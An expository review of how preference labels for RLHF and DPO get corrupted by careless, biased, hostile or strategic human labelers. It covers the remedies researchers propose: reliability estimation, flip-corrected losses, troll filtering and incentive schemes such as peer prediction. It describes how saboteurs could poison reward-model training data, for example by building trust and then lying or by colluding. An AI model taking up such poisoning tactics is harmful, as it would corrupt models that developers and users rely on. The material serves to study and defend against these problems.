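A labeler's trust value, $\alpha$, is the β of earlier teacher models, except that it can be negative. When two answers' scores differ by 1, a labeler with an $\alpha$ of −1 picks the better answer only 27% of the time. The algorithm learns the $\alpha$ values and the scores together, and can learn from a hostile labeler by treating her labels as reversed. In simulations with three reliable labelers and one hostile one, it estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.84 for the reliable labelers and about −0.84 for the hostile one. When the hostile labeler reversed her preferences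 only some of the time, her estimated $\alpha$ was close to zero or slightly positive, so the algorithm mostly ignored her. On four simulated robot tasks with hostile labelers, the method beat RIME, which looks for suspicious labels one at a time, and MCP, which augments the preference data to limit the damage from wrong labels.

A labeler who has judged only five pairs may look unreliable by chance. *PEBS* (2026) fits a separate correction for each labeler but pulls uncertain individual estimates toward the group's estimate, a standard statistical technique called shrinkage.

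### When most labelers share a fault

Now suppose that Ann and Bea always pick the longer answer, Cal always picks the better one, and the longer answer is better in six of the ten pairs. Ann and Bea agree every time, and Cal agrees with them six times. The Dawid–Skene method therefore rates Ann and Bea at 100% and Cal at 60%, even though Cal made no mistakes. It chooses the longer answer in every pair, so it gets four pairs wrong.

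Hosseini and colleagues' method has the same weakness. Reversing every score and every labeler's trust leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the labels can't distinguish three reliable labelers and one hostile one from one reliable labeler and three hostile ones. The algorithm starts by trusting everyone equally, and the majority then determines the direction of the scores. In 200 simulated runs of each mixture, it found the right direction every time with three reliable labelers and never with only one.

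Hosseini and colleagues also tried every mix of reliable, hostile and random labelers in groups of ten. The algorithm was right about 99% of the time when reliable labelers outnumbered hostile ones, and random labelers made little difference unless reliable and hostile labelers were nearly equal in number. When the starting scores were large and random, however, the algorithm found the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable labelers and one hostile one.

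A few pairs with trusted answers would settle the direction, as long as labelers couldn't recognize them.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal how tastes vary among labelers. Suppose half of one group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Both groups split 50–50 on every pair. If each person judges only one pair, the two groups produce identical data, even though B is the first choice of half the second group and of nobody in the first. Asking people to rank all three answers would reveal the difference.

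### Correcting for flipped labels

Developers who don't know who gave each label can still correct for the overall error rate. Training works by minimizing a loss, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a known fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are random flips and replace the usual DPO loss with

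$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{observed}} - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $L_{\text{observed}}$ is the loss for the label as given, and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ is the loss for the opposite label. Suppose the labeler really preferred A, the model gives that choice a probability of 73%, and 20% of labels are flipped. The ordinary loss is 0.313 for a vote for A and 1.313 for a vote for B. The corrected loss is −0.020 for a vote for A and 1.647 for a vote for B. Since 80% of the labels are votes for A, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which equals the ordinary loss without any flips.

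An older method called conservative DPO adds the second term instead of subtracting it. Flipping 20% of labels shrinks a true gap of 1 to 0.57. With enough data, the corrected loss restores the gap to 1, while the conservative loss makes the model more cautious by shrinking the gap further, to 0.34.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 large, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preferences with 40% of the labels flipped. Another model scored the reviews from 0 to 1. The average was 0.99 with the corrected loss, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. With clean labels, the average for ordinary DPO was also 0.99.

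Chowdhury and colleagues had flipped those labels themselves, so they knew the error rate. For a real dataset of conversations, they tried four possible error rates and chose 10%, which gave the best accuracy on test pairs. The corrected loss then improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. However, they calculate that when 40% of labels are wrong, the corrected loss still needs about 25 times as many labels as training on clean data does.

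This correction fails when some labelers have a fixed habit. In the earlier example, the better answer is the shorter one and has a true lead of 0.3, but 20% of labelers always pick the longer answer. Ordinary fitting puts the better answer behind by 0.16. Correcting for 20% random flips puts it behind by 0.27, because the correction widens every gap, including those that favor the worse answer.

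Another approach is to look for individual labels that are probably wrong. *RIME* (2024), which works with simulated robots, compares each label with the current reward model's prediction and learns mainly from the labels that roughly match. It would probably discard the sarcastic labeler's 7 out of 7 for gibberish, because that vote is so far from the prediction. But it could discard an honest vote from someone with unusual needs for the same reason. And if most labelers favor long answers, the reward model soon will too, so their votes will match its predictions.

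Hosseini and colleagues list several successors. TREND (2025) also reduces the influence of labels that are probably wrong. RAPL (2025) weights each judgment by its estimated reliability. RE-PO (2026) jointly estimates the reliability of each labeler and the correctness of each label, combining sample selection with the approach of Dawid and Skene.

### Judging users nobody has vetted

OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better. Users know more about their own questions than a hired labeler would, but nobody pays them to be careful. OpenAI also can't easily test them, because it doesn't control what they ask and rarely gets two people's judgments of the same pair.

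Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. A user who reads carefully should pick the stronger model's answer more often than a user who clicks at random. If careful users pick it a fraction $\mu$ of the time, then a user with attentiveness $\eta$, from 0 to 1, should pick it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

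If $\mu$ is 74%, a fully attentive user should pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a random clicker about 25 times. The company has to know $\mu$ from another source, such as a few dozen pairs judged by experts. Otherwise it can't tell whether a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time is fully attentive with $\mu$ at 60%, or only 20% attentive with $\mu$ at 100%.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each judged 50 pairs. Attentive choices were generated with a reward model, and the rest were coin flips. They dropped the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a model with DPO on the remaining labels. The table shows how often the trained model beat the version from before this training.

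| Models that wrote the answers | $\mu$ | No filter | Filter by estimated attentiveness | Filter by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

If the two models are equally good, careful and careless users make the same choices on average, so the filter can't tell them apart. A very weak second model makes careless users easy to spot but produces less useful training data.

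An attentive user can fail this test if she asks questions on which the stronger model has little advantage. If the stronger model wins only 60% of the time on her questions, but the company assumes 74%, she will appear to be 42% attentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by the kind of question they ask. A user who always picks the longer answer can pass without reading if the stronger model writes more. Someone who judges recipes and code honestly and lies only about politics can also pass the test.

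Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied users who may be hostile. Their learner classified messages as safe or unsafe, using labels from trolls and from helpers, who label correctly. Half of the users in each test were trolls.

The best method trained classifiers on part of the data and compared their predictions with the labels in the rest. It first discarded everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often. Then, for the remaining users, it discarded only the individual labels that disagreed.

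| Type of troll | Error without a filter | Error with the two-stage filter | Error after perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Marks everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Posts only subtly unsafe messages and marks them safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

Both stages of the filter were necessary. For trolls who reversed most of their labels, discarding only individual labels left an error of 19%, and discarding only whole users left 23%. The filter was also wasteful, since only 54% of the data it discarded in that test came from trolls. When every user was a helper, the filter raised the error from 4% to 5%.

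Every method failed against the trolls in the last row, whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. The data contained no correct labels for similar messages, so the classifiers had no evidence that the trolls' labels were wrong. The same problem arises when a saboteur is the only person to judge an unusual question.

The researchers also tried to detect bad messages that people sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had released to the public. Crowd workers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations. A filter that combined a message's own score with the same user's average score found bad messages more accurately than one that considered each message alone. This result supports keeping track of users. It doesn't show that the filter would catch false labels, because these users hadn't labeled anything.

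### Choosing whom to ask

These methods all sort labels after people have given them, but a learner can also decide whom to ask next. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) selects questions by how much the answers are expected to improve the learner's decisions. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) lets the learner choose between asking a particular teacher and acting on what it already knows. On a simulated task of recommending conferences, a learner that chose its teacher earned consistently more reward than one that got a teacher at random, which typically failed to identify the best option.

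A teacher who sometimes makes mistakes can be more useful than one who never does. A teacher who always picks the better answer will pick A whether it leads by 0.1 or by 3. One who follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks A about 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so the learner can estimate the size of the gap from how often she errs. This helps when the learner has to weigh a small improvement on one question against a large one on another.

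*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) models each teacher's skill by subject rather than with a single reliability number, because a lawyer may judge contracts well but guess about chemistry. The method jointly chooses which conversation to get feedback on and which teacher to ask. In the paper's experiments, this gave better reward estimates than choosing only the conversation or only the teacher.

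A learner that chooses its teachers gives the most influence to those who seem most useful. A strategic teacher could answer carefully until the learner relied on her and then start to lie.

### Changing the teacher instead of the model

If a teacher model doesn't match how people behave, a developer can also try to change how they behave. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery van game. The player loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the destination.

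Suppose one clip shows the van making three moves away from the destination and picking up two coins, for a total of −1. Another shows it making three moves straight toward the destination, for −3. A person who judges by partial return, the points collected so far, prefers the first clip. A person who judges by regret, the points that bad decisions will lose in the end, prefers the second, because the detour earns two points but adds six moves to the journey. A learner that assumes one standard will misinterpret the preferences of a person who uses the other.

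The researchers tried three ways of getting people to use a given standard:

- Displaying each clip's partial return or regret made people's choices fit the corresponding model significantly better. About 40 people took part in each condition. A real developer couldn't do this, because calculating either number requires already knowing the reward.
- Training people to calculate one of the numbers themselves also worked, with 10 people per condition.
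- Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" had a smaller effect, with nine people per condition. Asking about "immediate outcomes" moved people significantly toward partial return, but asking about "better decision-making" didn't significantly move them toward regret.

A closer fit didn't always lead to a better reward function. People trained to choose by partial return did so, but the learner learned comparatively poorly from their choices, because such choices can leave the reward function ambiguous.

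Some participants learned to use a standard in the delivery game and then judged clips from a new spaceship game. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret didn't. The people trained in regret also reported more trouble focusing, which suggests that training can tire people. Untrained people's choices fitted regret better than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted partial return, so it would apparently have been easier in this case to change the learner's assumption than to train people.

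One objection to such training is that it changes what the labels are supposed to measure. If a developer teaches labelers to judge by a formula, their labels may show only that they learned the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. Their experiments fit this reply, because every participant learned the same scoring rules before judging any clips.

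The reply is less convincing for chatbots, where labelers don't get a list of scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves compare labeling to answering a survey, which may not reveal a stable preference. A labeler who makes up her mind on the spot may value whatever the question draws her attention to. Whether that matters depends on her job. Under Coyne's extension model, her job is to apply the developers' standard, so teaching it to her is ordinary training. If her job is to represent the public, the same training could replace the public's judgment with the developers'.

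### Which faults each remedy can handle

In the table below, a lazy labeler always picks the longer answer, a tired one makes more random mistakes as the day goes on, a hostile one always picks the worse answer, and a strategic one lies only about a few questions that matter to her. Experiments support several entries for random and hostile labelers. Most of the other entries are inferred from how the methods work.

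| Remedy | Random | Lazy | Tired | Hostile | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating each labeler's reliability | Helps | Helps if few do it | Helps a little | Helps if few do it | Fails |
| Loss corrected for flips | Helps if the error rate is known | Can make it worse | Helps a little | Helps if her labels are spread evenly | Fails |
| Discarding implausible labels | Helps | Helps if few do it | Helps | Helps if few do it | Fails if her lies are plausible |
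| Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one | Helps | Fails if the stronger model writes more | Helps a little | Helps | Fails |
| Discarding trolls and their labels | Helps | Helps if few do it | Helps | Helps, except with gaslight trolls | Fails if her lies are plausible |
| Training labelers | No effect | Helps if she didn't know better | Can tire her more | No effect | May help her lie |

Choosing whom to ask has no row because it works only as well as the reliability estimates behind it.

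Tired labelers are a problem for any method that estimates a single accuracy for each person. Suppose a labeler is right 90% of the time in the morning and 60% in the afternoon. Her average is 75%, so the learner gives her labels too little weight in the morning and too much in the afternoon. A separate estimate for each part of the day would be more accurate, but each would be based on fewer labels.

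A strategic labeler can lie and still keep a good record. If she judges 95 of 100 pairs honestly, with 90% accuracy, and lies about the other five, she is still right about 86% of the time. The learner will trust her on those five pairs as much as on the rest. The pessimistic median and payments for honesty are designed instead to remove her reason to lie.

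## Paying and weighting teachers so that honesty is worthwhile

How to remove a labeler's reason to give false labels depends on what she gains from them. Someone who clicks without reading saves effort and doesn't mind which answer wins, so a developer can change her behavior by paying more for careful work. Pay can give them an immediate aim in common, which is all Grice's mechanics needed. Someone who marks down good answers to push the model toward her own views is already reading carefully. A bonus for accuracy will sway her only if she values it more than the change in the model.

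### The bonus at which care pays

Say that reading two answers properly takes a labeler a minute longer than guessing, and she values her time at $18 an hour. Care then costs her $0.30 a pair. One pair in ten is a hidden check question. She gets 90% of these right if she reads and 50% if she guesses. If every correct check earns a bonus of $b$, reading raises her expected pay by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) × $b$ per pair, which exceeds $0.30 once $b$ is above $7.50. In general, care pays if

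$$b > \frac{\text{cost of care}}{\text{chance of a check} \times \text{gain in accuracy from care}}$$

With a bonus of $7.50 for each correct check, a careful labeler expects to earn $67.50 in bonuses per 100 pairs, but a guesser expects $37.50. The platform can avoid paying for guesses by instead adding $3.75 for each correct check and deducting $3.75 for each wrong one. The guesser then expects to earn nothing on average, and the careful labeler expects $30, which is exactly what her extra time is worth.

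The bonus has to beat the best shortcut available, and guessing is rarely the best. The table assumes that the shortcuts take no time.

| Instead of reading, she | Checks she gets right | Bonus needed per correct check |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | $7.50 |
| Picks the longer answer | 80% | $30 |
| Asks a chatbot | 90% | No bonus is enough |

If a chatbot is more accurate than a teacher, a bigger bonus for correct answers gives her more reason to use it. The bonus can't by itself ensure that she relies on her own judgment, so the platform would also have to monitor how she works.

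### Contracts for preference labelers

Companies may prefer to pay a single bonus to everyone who passes a test. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how labelers adjust their effort to such a test. If the pass mark is 80%, the labeler in the example needs to read only three pairs in four to average 80%. With ten checks she might still fail through bad luck, so she reads more to be safe. A thousand checks measure her more accurately, so she can aim much closer to the pass mark with little risk of failing.

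The company can respond by moving the pass mark, but it still gains less from extra checks than standard statistics would suggest. If a labeler's effort were fixed, the chance of failing a good labeler would shrink exponentially with the number of checks, $n$. Liu and colleagues prove that, because she adjusts her effort, this chance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the best such contract. Going from 25 checks to 100 divides the chance by about 2.4.

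*How Humans Help LLMs*, which shares several authors with that paper, finds that paying labelers steadily more as they pass a larger share of checks does better. With $n$ checks, the company's loss from not seeing effort directly then falls in proportion to $1/n$, so going from 25 checks to 100 divides it by four. Both results assume that labelers dislike risk. Liu and colleagues add that this kind of pay gives the company less control over how careful a labeler is.

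Even under ideal conditions, telling good labelers from poor ones took roughly 100 to 500 expert checks per labeler on three of the four datasets in *How Humans Help LLMs*. A company that could afford that many expert judgments could hire the experts as labelers.

Repeated pairs are cheaper than expert checks and can be far more informative. Suppose that 75% of careful people prefer the same answer in each pair, and that a labeler reads nine pairs in ten and guesses the rest. If she repeats 95% of the choices she makes carefully, one repeated pair gives about as much information as 36 expert checks, by the paper's measure. But the people who judged chatbot answers again after three days repeated only 68% of their choices. At that rate, a repeated pair gives about as much information as two expert checks.

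Paying for consistency would also give every bonus to a labeler who always picks the longer answer.

Liu and colleagues recommend check questions that have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. Their candidates are the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and they suggest that experts then screen these pairs. Screening matters because a reward model that overvalues length may be most confident about pairs in which one answer is much longer.

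They tested this on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Ninety people each judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were checks. Getting both checks right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half of the participants, the checks looked like ordinary pairs, while for the rest, the same pairs included an instruction to select a particular response. The table shows accuracy on the other seven pairs.

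| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking checks separated good labelers from poor ones somewhat better, but with 45 people in each group, that advantage could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

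### Judgments with no known answer

When there is no answer key, a platform can compare one labeler's judgments with another's. But paying labelers to agree penalizes anyone who notices something unusual. Suppose one chatbot answer in ten is harmful, and careful labelers flag 80% of the harmful answers and, by mistake, 10% of the harmless ones. When one careful labeler flags an answer, a second will flag it only 43% of the time. If each agreement earns a dollar, the first labeler can expect to earn more by calling the answer fine, even though she thinks it is harmful.

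Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a solution in 2005, which they called peer prediction. It pays a labeler for how well her report predicts someone else's:

1. She reports "harmful" or "fine".
2. The platform calculates how likely another labeler is to say "harmful", given her report. Here that is 43% if she said "harmful" and 12% if she said "fine".
3. It looks up what a randomly chosen peer said about the same answer.
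4. It pays her by a scoring rule that rewards accurate predictions, such as $1-(1-q)^2$ dollars, where $q$ is the probability that the calculation gave to the peer's actual report.

| Her report | Peer says "harmful" | Peer says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | $0.67 | $0.82 |
| "Fine" | $0.22 | $0.99 |

A labeler who believes the answer is harmful now expects about $0.76 for saying so and $0.66 for hiding it. One who believes it is fine expects $0.90 for saying so and $0.80 for calling it harmful. Honesty therefore pays best if everyone else is honest, which makes it an equilibrium, meaning that no labeler gains by changing her behavior alone.

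Everyone saying "fine" without reading anything is also an equilibrium. Each labeler then gets $0.99, compared with an average of $0.87 if everyone is honest, so the best-paid strategy gives the developer no information. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) points out that the method also requires the platform to know the three percentages in advance.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, deals with both problems by asking for more:

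1. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer.
2. Her answer earns the logarithm of its actual share divided by its typical predicted share (the geometric mean of the predictions).
3. She also earns more if her own predictions are accurate.

If 30% of labelers call an answer harmful and the typical prediction was 20%, saying "harmful" earns ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and saying "fine" earns ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. The minority answer earns more because it is more common than predicted. This rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence of what others think. A labeler who sees harm expects more people to agree with her than labelers who see none will predict, so she expects "harmful" to be more common than predicted. If everyone says "fine" and predicts that everyone else will too, they each earn ln(1), or zero, from the second step.

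This method requires an extra question about every item, and its guarantee relies on many people answering each one. Standard preference labeling often gets only one judgment per pair.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a simpler remedy in 2013. Their method pays a person for agreeing with a peer on the same item, and deducts money if the person's report on one item matches a peer's report on a different item. People who all say "fine" match in both cases, so the bonus and the penalty cancel. The method requires the items to be statistically alike, but comparisons aren't, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C.

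### A bonus and a penalty for comparisons

Chen and colleagues turn that pattern into a payment rule. Ann compares answers A and B, Bea compares B and C, and Cal compares A and C. Ann's pay depends on what the other two chose:

| Bea prefers | Cal prefers | Ann's pay for choosing A | Ann's pay for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | A to C | +2 | −2 |
| C to B | C to A | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | A to C | 0 | 0 |
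| B to C | C to A | −2 | +2 |

In the first row, Bea's and Cal's choices put A above C and C above B, which supports choosing A over B. The last row supports the reverse. The middle rows show only that C is very good or very bad. (Adding 2 to every payment would ensure that nobody owes money.)

If the others are honest, Ann earns the most by being honest too. If everyone clicks at random, or always clicks the left-hand button, the average payment is zero. The proof covers a broad family of preference models, including Bradley-Terry. It also shows that honesty pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy. If everyone reversed every choice, they would earn the same as honest labelers. Equilibria in which people follow different strategies might pay more, but Chen and colleagues think these equilibria would take too much coordination to arise naturally.

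However, labelers who share a habit can earn more than honest ones without coordinating. Suppose they all pick the longer answer. Their choices are then perfectly consistent, as if length were quality. C falls between A and B in length a third of the time, so the average payment is about 0.67. Honest labelers who each pick the better answer 80% of the time average only 0.24. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that labelers observe only which answer they prefer. Labelers who all asked the same chatbot could profit in the same way.

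Chen and colleagues tested the rule on an existing dataset in which 249 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The rule would have given over 75% of people a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. Someone who answered randomly while the others were honest would also have tended to earn less. They chose a fairly uniform group, all women aged 30 to 49, but report that the rule held up with more varied groups. Nobody ranked the sushi to earn these payments, so the test shows that the rule pays more for real preferences than for random ones, but not that it would make people honest.

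The rule assumes that labelers have similar tastes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when opinion is polarized, because someone in one camp may earn more by giving the other camp's answers. The blind labeler who dislikes tables could have to choose between honesty and higher pay on every pair that includes a table.

More recent work loosens some of these requirements. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay people according to how many pairs they rank in the same order as one randomly chosen peer. Their rule covers partial rankings and people who differ from one another, and they tested it on simulated data and the sushi rankings. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. It identifies the biggest practical barrier as the assumption that everyone starts with the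 same beliefs about which answers are likely, and proves that a large, diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in those beliefs.

### Influence as payment

For labelers who want influence, the platform can make influence itself the reward for accuracy. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe a system that works in rounds, perhaps weekly:

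1. For each pair, each labeler reports how likely she thinks it is that the first answer is better.
2. The system takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model on it.
3. Customers use the model, and their experience reveals which answer was really preferable.
4. The system updates each labeler's weight:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \times (1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error})$$

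The error is the gap between a labeler's report and the outcome (1 or 0), and $\alpha$ sets how fast weights change. Everyone's weight tends to fall, but the most accurate labeler's falls most slowly, so her share of the total grows.

A labeler who is scored by the squared error of her stated probability does best, on average, by reporting what she believes. If she believes that the first of two answers has a 70% chance of being better, and says so, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, it rises to 0.30.

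Other sensible-looking rules reward exaggeration. In a follow-up paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider a rule that gives full weight to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight to those within 0.5, and none to the rest. Someone who thinks the outcome is 60% likely expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports 60%, but 0.6 if she reports 80% or more.

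Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, which is how much more squared error the system accumulates than the best single labeler would have. Suppose that one of five labelers is always right and the other four always report 50%. If the right answer is the first one, an equal-weight average gives 60%, for an error of 0.4² = 0.16 every time. With one comparison per round, the regret would be:

| Rounds | Equal weights | Adjusted weights |
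|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 68 |

With equal weights, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$, because the system never learns whom to trust. With adjusted weights and a suitable $\alpha$, Hao and Duan prove that regret among $N$ labelers is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

so a hundred times as many rounds raises this limit only tenfold. The evidence is this proof and a set of simulations. In one simulation, with five labelers and 100 rounds of 50 comparisons, the weights came to reflect how accurate each labeler was. The researchers generated both the labelers' preferences and the true outcomes at random, so no human labeler has shown that the rule makes people honest.

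The proof also assumes that each labeler wants as much weight as possible over the whole period. Hao and Duan therefore conclude that the median isn't truthful, although it gives people who care about the result no reason to lie. In their model, every labeler wants to be the median, so they may all report the same arbitrary number. The follow-up instead criticizes the median for the regret it incurs even when every labeler is honest.

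A labeler who wants weight in order to use it is a different problem. In a system the size of that simulation, $\alpha$ would be about 0.12. If she believed that an answer had a 90% chance of being better but reported 0%, she would expect to lose only about 0.2% of her weight. In the last round, she would lose nothing by lying.

The rule also requires that the true answer become known later. The follow-up applies it to questions such as whether a road was congested, which pavement sensors can verify, and says that ordinary crowdsourcing lacks this kind of verification. No comparable check can show which of two condolence letters is better. Judging labelers by their agreement with each other is no substitute, because Hao and Duan prove that strategic workers can then increase their own weight by siding with the majority.

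### Charging for influence

Teachers can also pay for their influence. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose three organizations are training a chatbot together and must choose between a cautious version and a bold one. The table shows what each version is worth to each of them, in thousands of dollars.

| | Cautious | Bold |
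|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 0 |
| Newspaper | 0 | 6 |
| Games studio | 0 | 3 |

If all three are honest, the cautious version wins by 10 to 9. Without the hospital, the other two would have had the bold version, worth a total of 9 to them, so the hospital pays 9. If the newspaper claims that the bold version is worth 8 to it, that version wins by 11 to 10. But the newspaper must then pay 7 for a version worth only 6 to it, because the others get 3 instead of 10.

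*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) adapts this to groups that each submit a reward model and report their size. The standard payments don't directly fit because of the penalty for differing from the first-stage model, but the paper proves that a generalized version is strategyproof and that no group loses by taking part. Charging money also avoids the 1/*k* limit on strategyproof methods without payments.

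These payments go from the teachers to the developer. That might suit companies sharing a model, but a labeler earning $15 an hour won't pay to have her opinion counted. Measuring preferences in money also gives richer people more say.

Collusion easily defeats the scheme. If the newspaper and the games studio each claim that the bold version is worth 20, it wins by 40 to 10. Neither pays anything, because the bold version would still have won, by 20 to 10, even if one of them had been left out.

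### What labelers have to understand and want

An incentive works only if people can tell what it rewards. Liu and colleagues could explain their bonus in two sentences, but few labelers could check a truth-serum payment, which depends on logarithms and other people's predictions. A platform could tell labelers that honesty pays best, but they would have to trust the platform, and the Google raters who described mysterious automated grading might not.

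Even a labeler who understands the rule may not want the highest average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that traditional guarantees cover average scores and assume that each extra point is worth the same to her. Suppose honesty earns her either 12 or 6 points with equal probability, while copying the likely majority always earns 8. Honesty has the higher average, but if she needs 8 points to keep her job, copying is safer. Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger standard, under which honesty is best for anyone who prefers more points to fewer. They found that no existing method meets it without strong assumptions.

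There is little evidence that people respond to any of these payments. Participants in the Prolific test were paid, but each judged only nine pairs, and the tests on sushi rankings and simulated labelers didn't involve paying anyone. None of these tests could show whether people would learn to exploit a rule over weeks of work.

Schemes that pay for accuracy or agreement also assume that nothing outside the scheme matters more to the labeler. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave out people who want to distort the ranking. If each false label costs a labeler $1 on average, lying about five pairs costs her $5. That may deter someone with a mild preference about how the chatbot behaves, but not someone whose employer sells a rival product.
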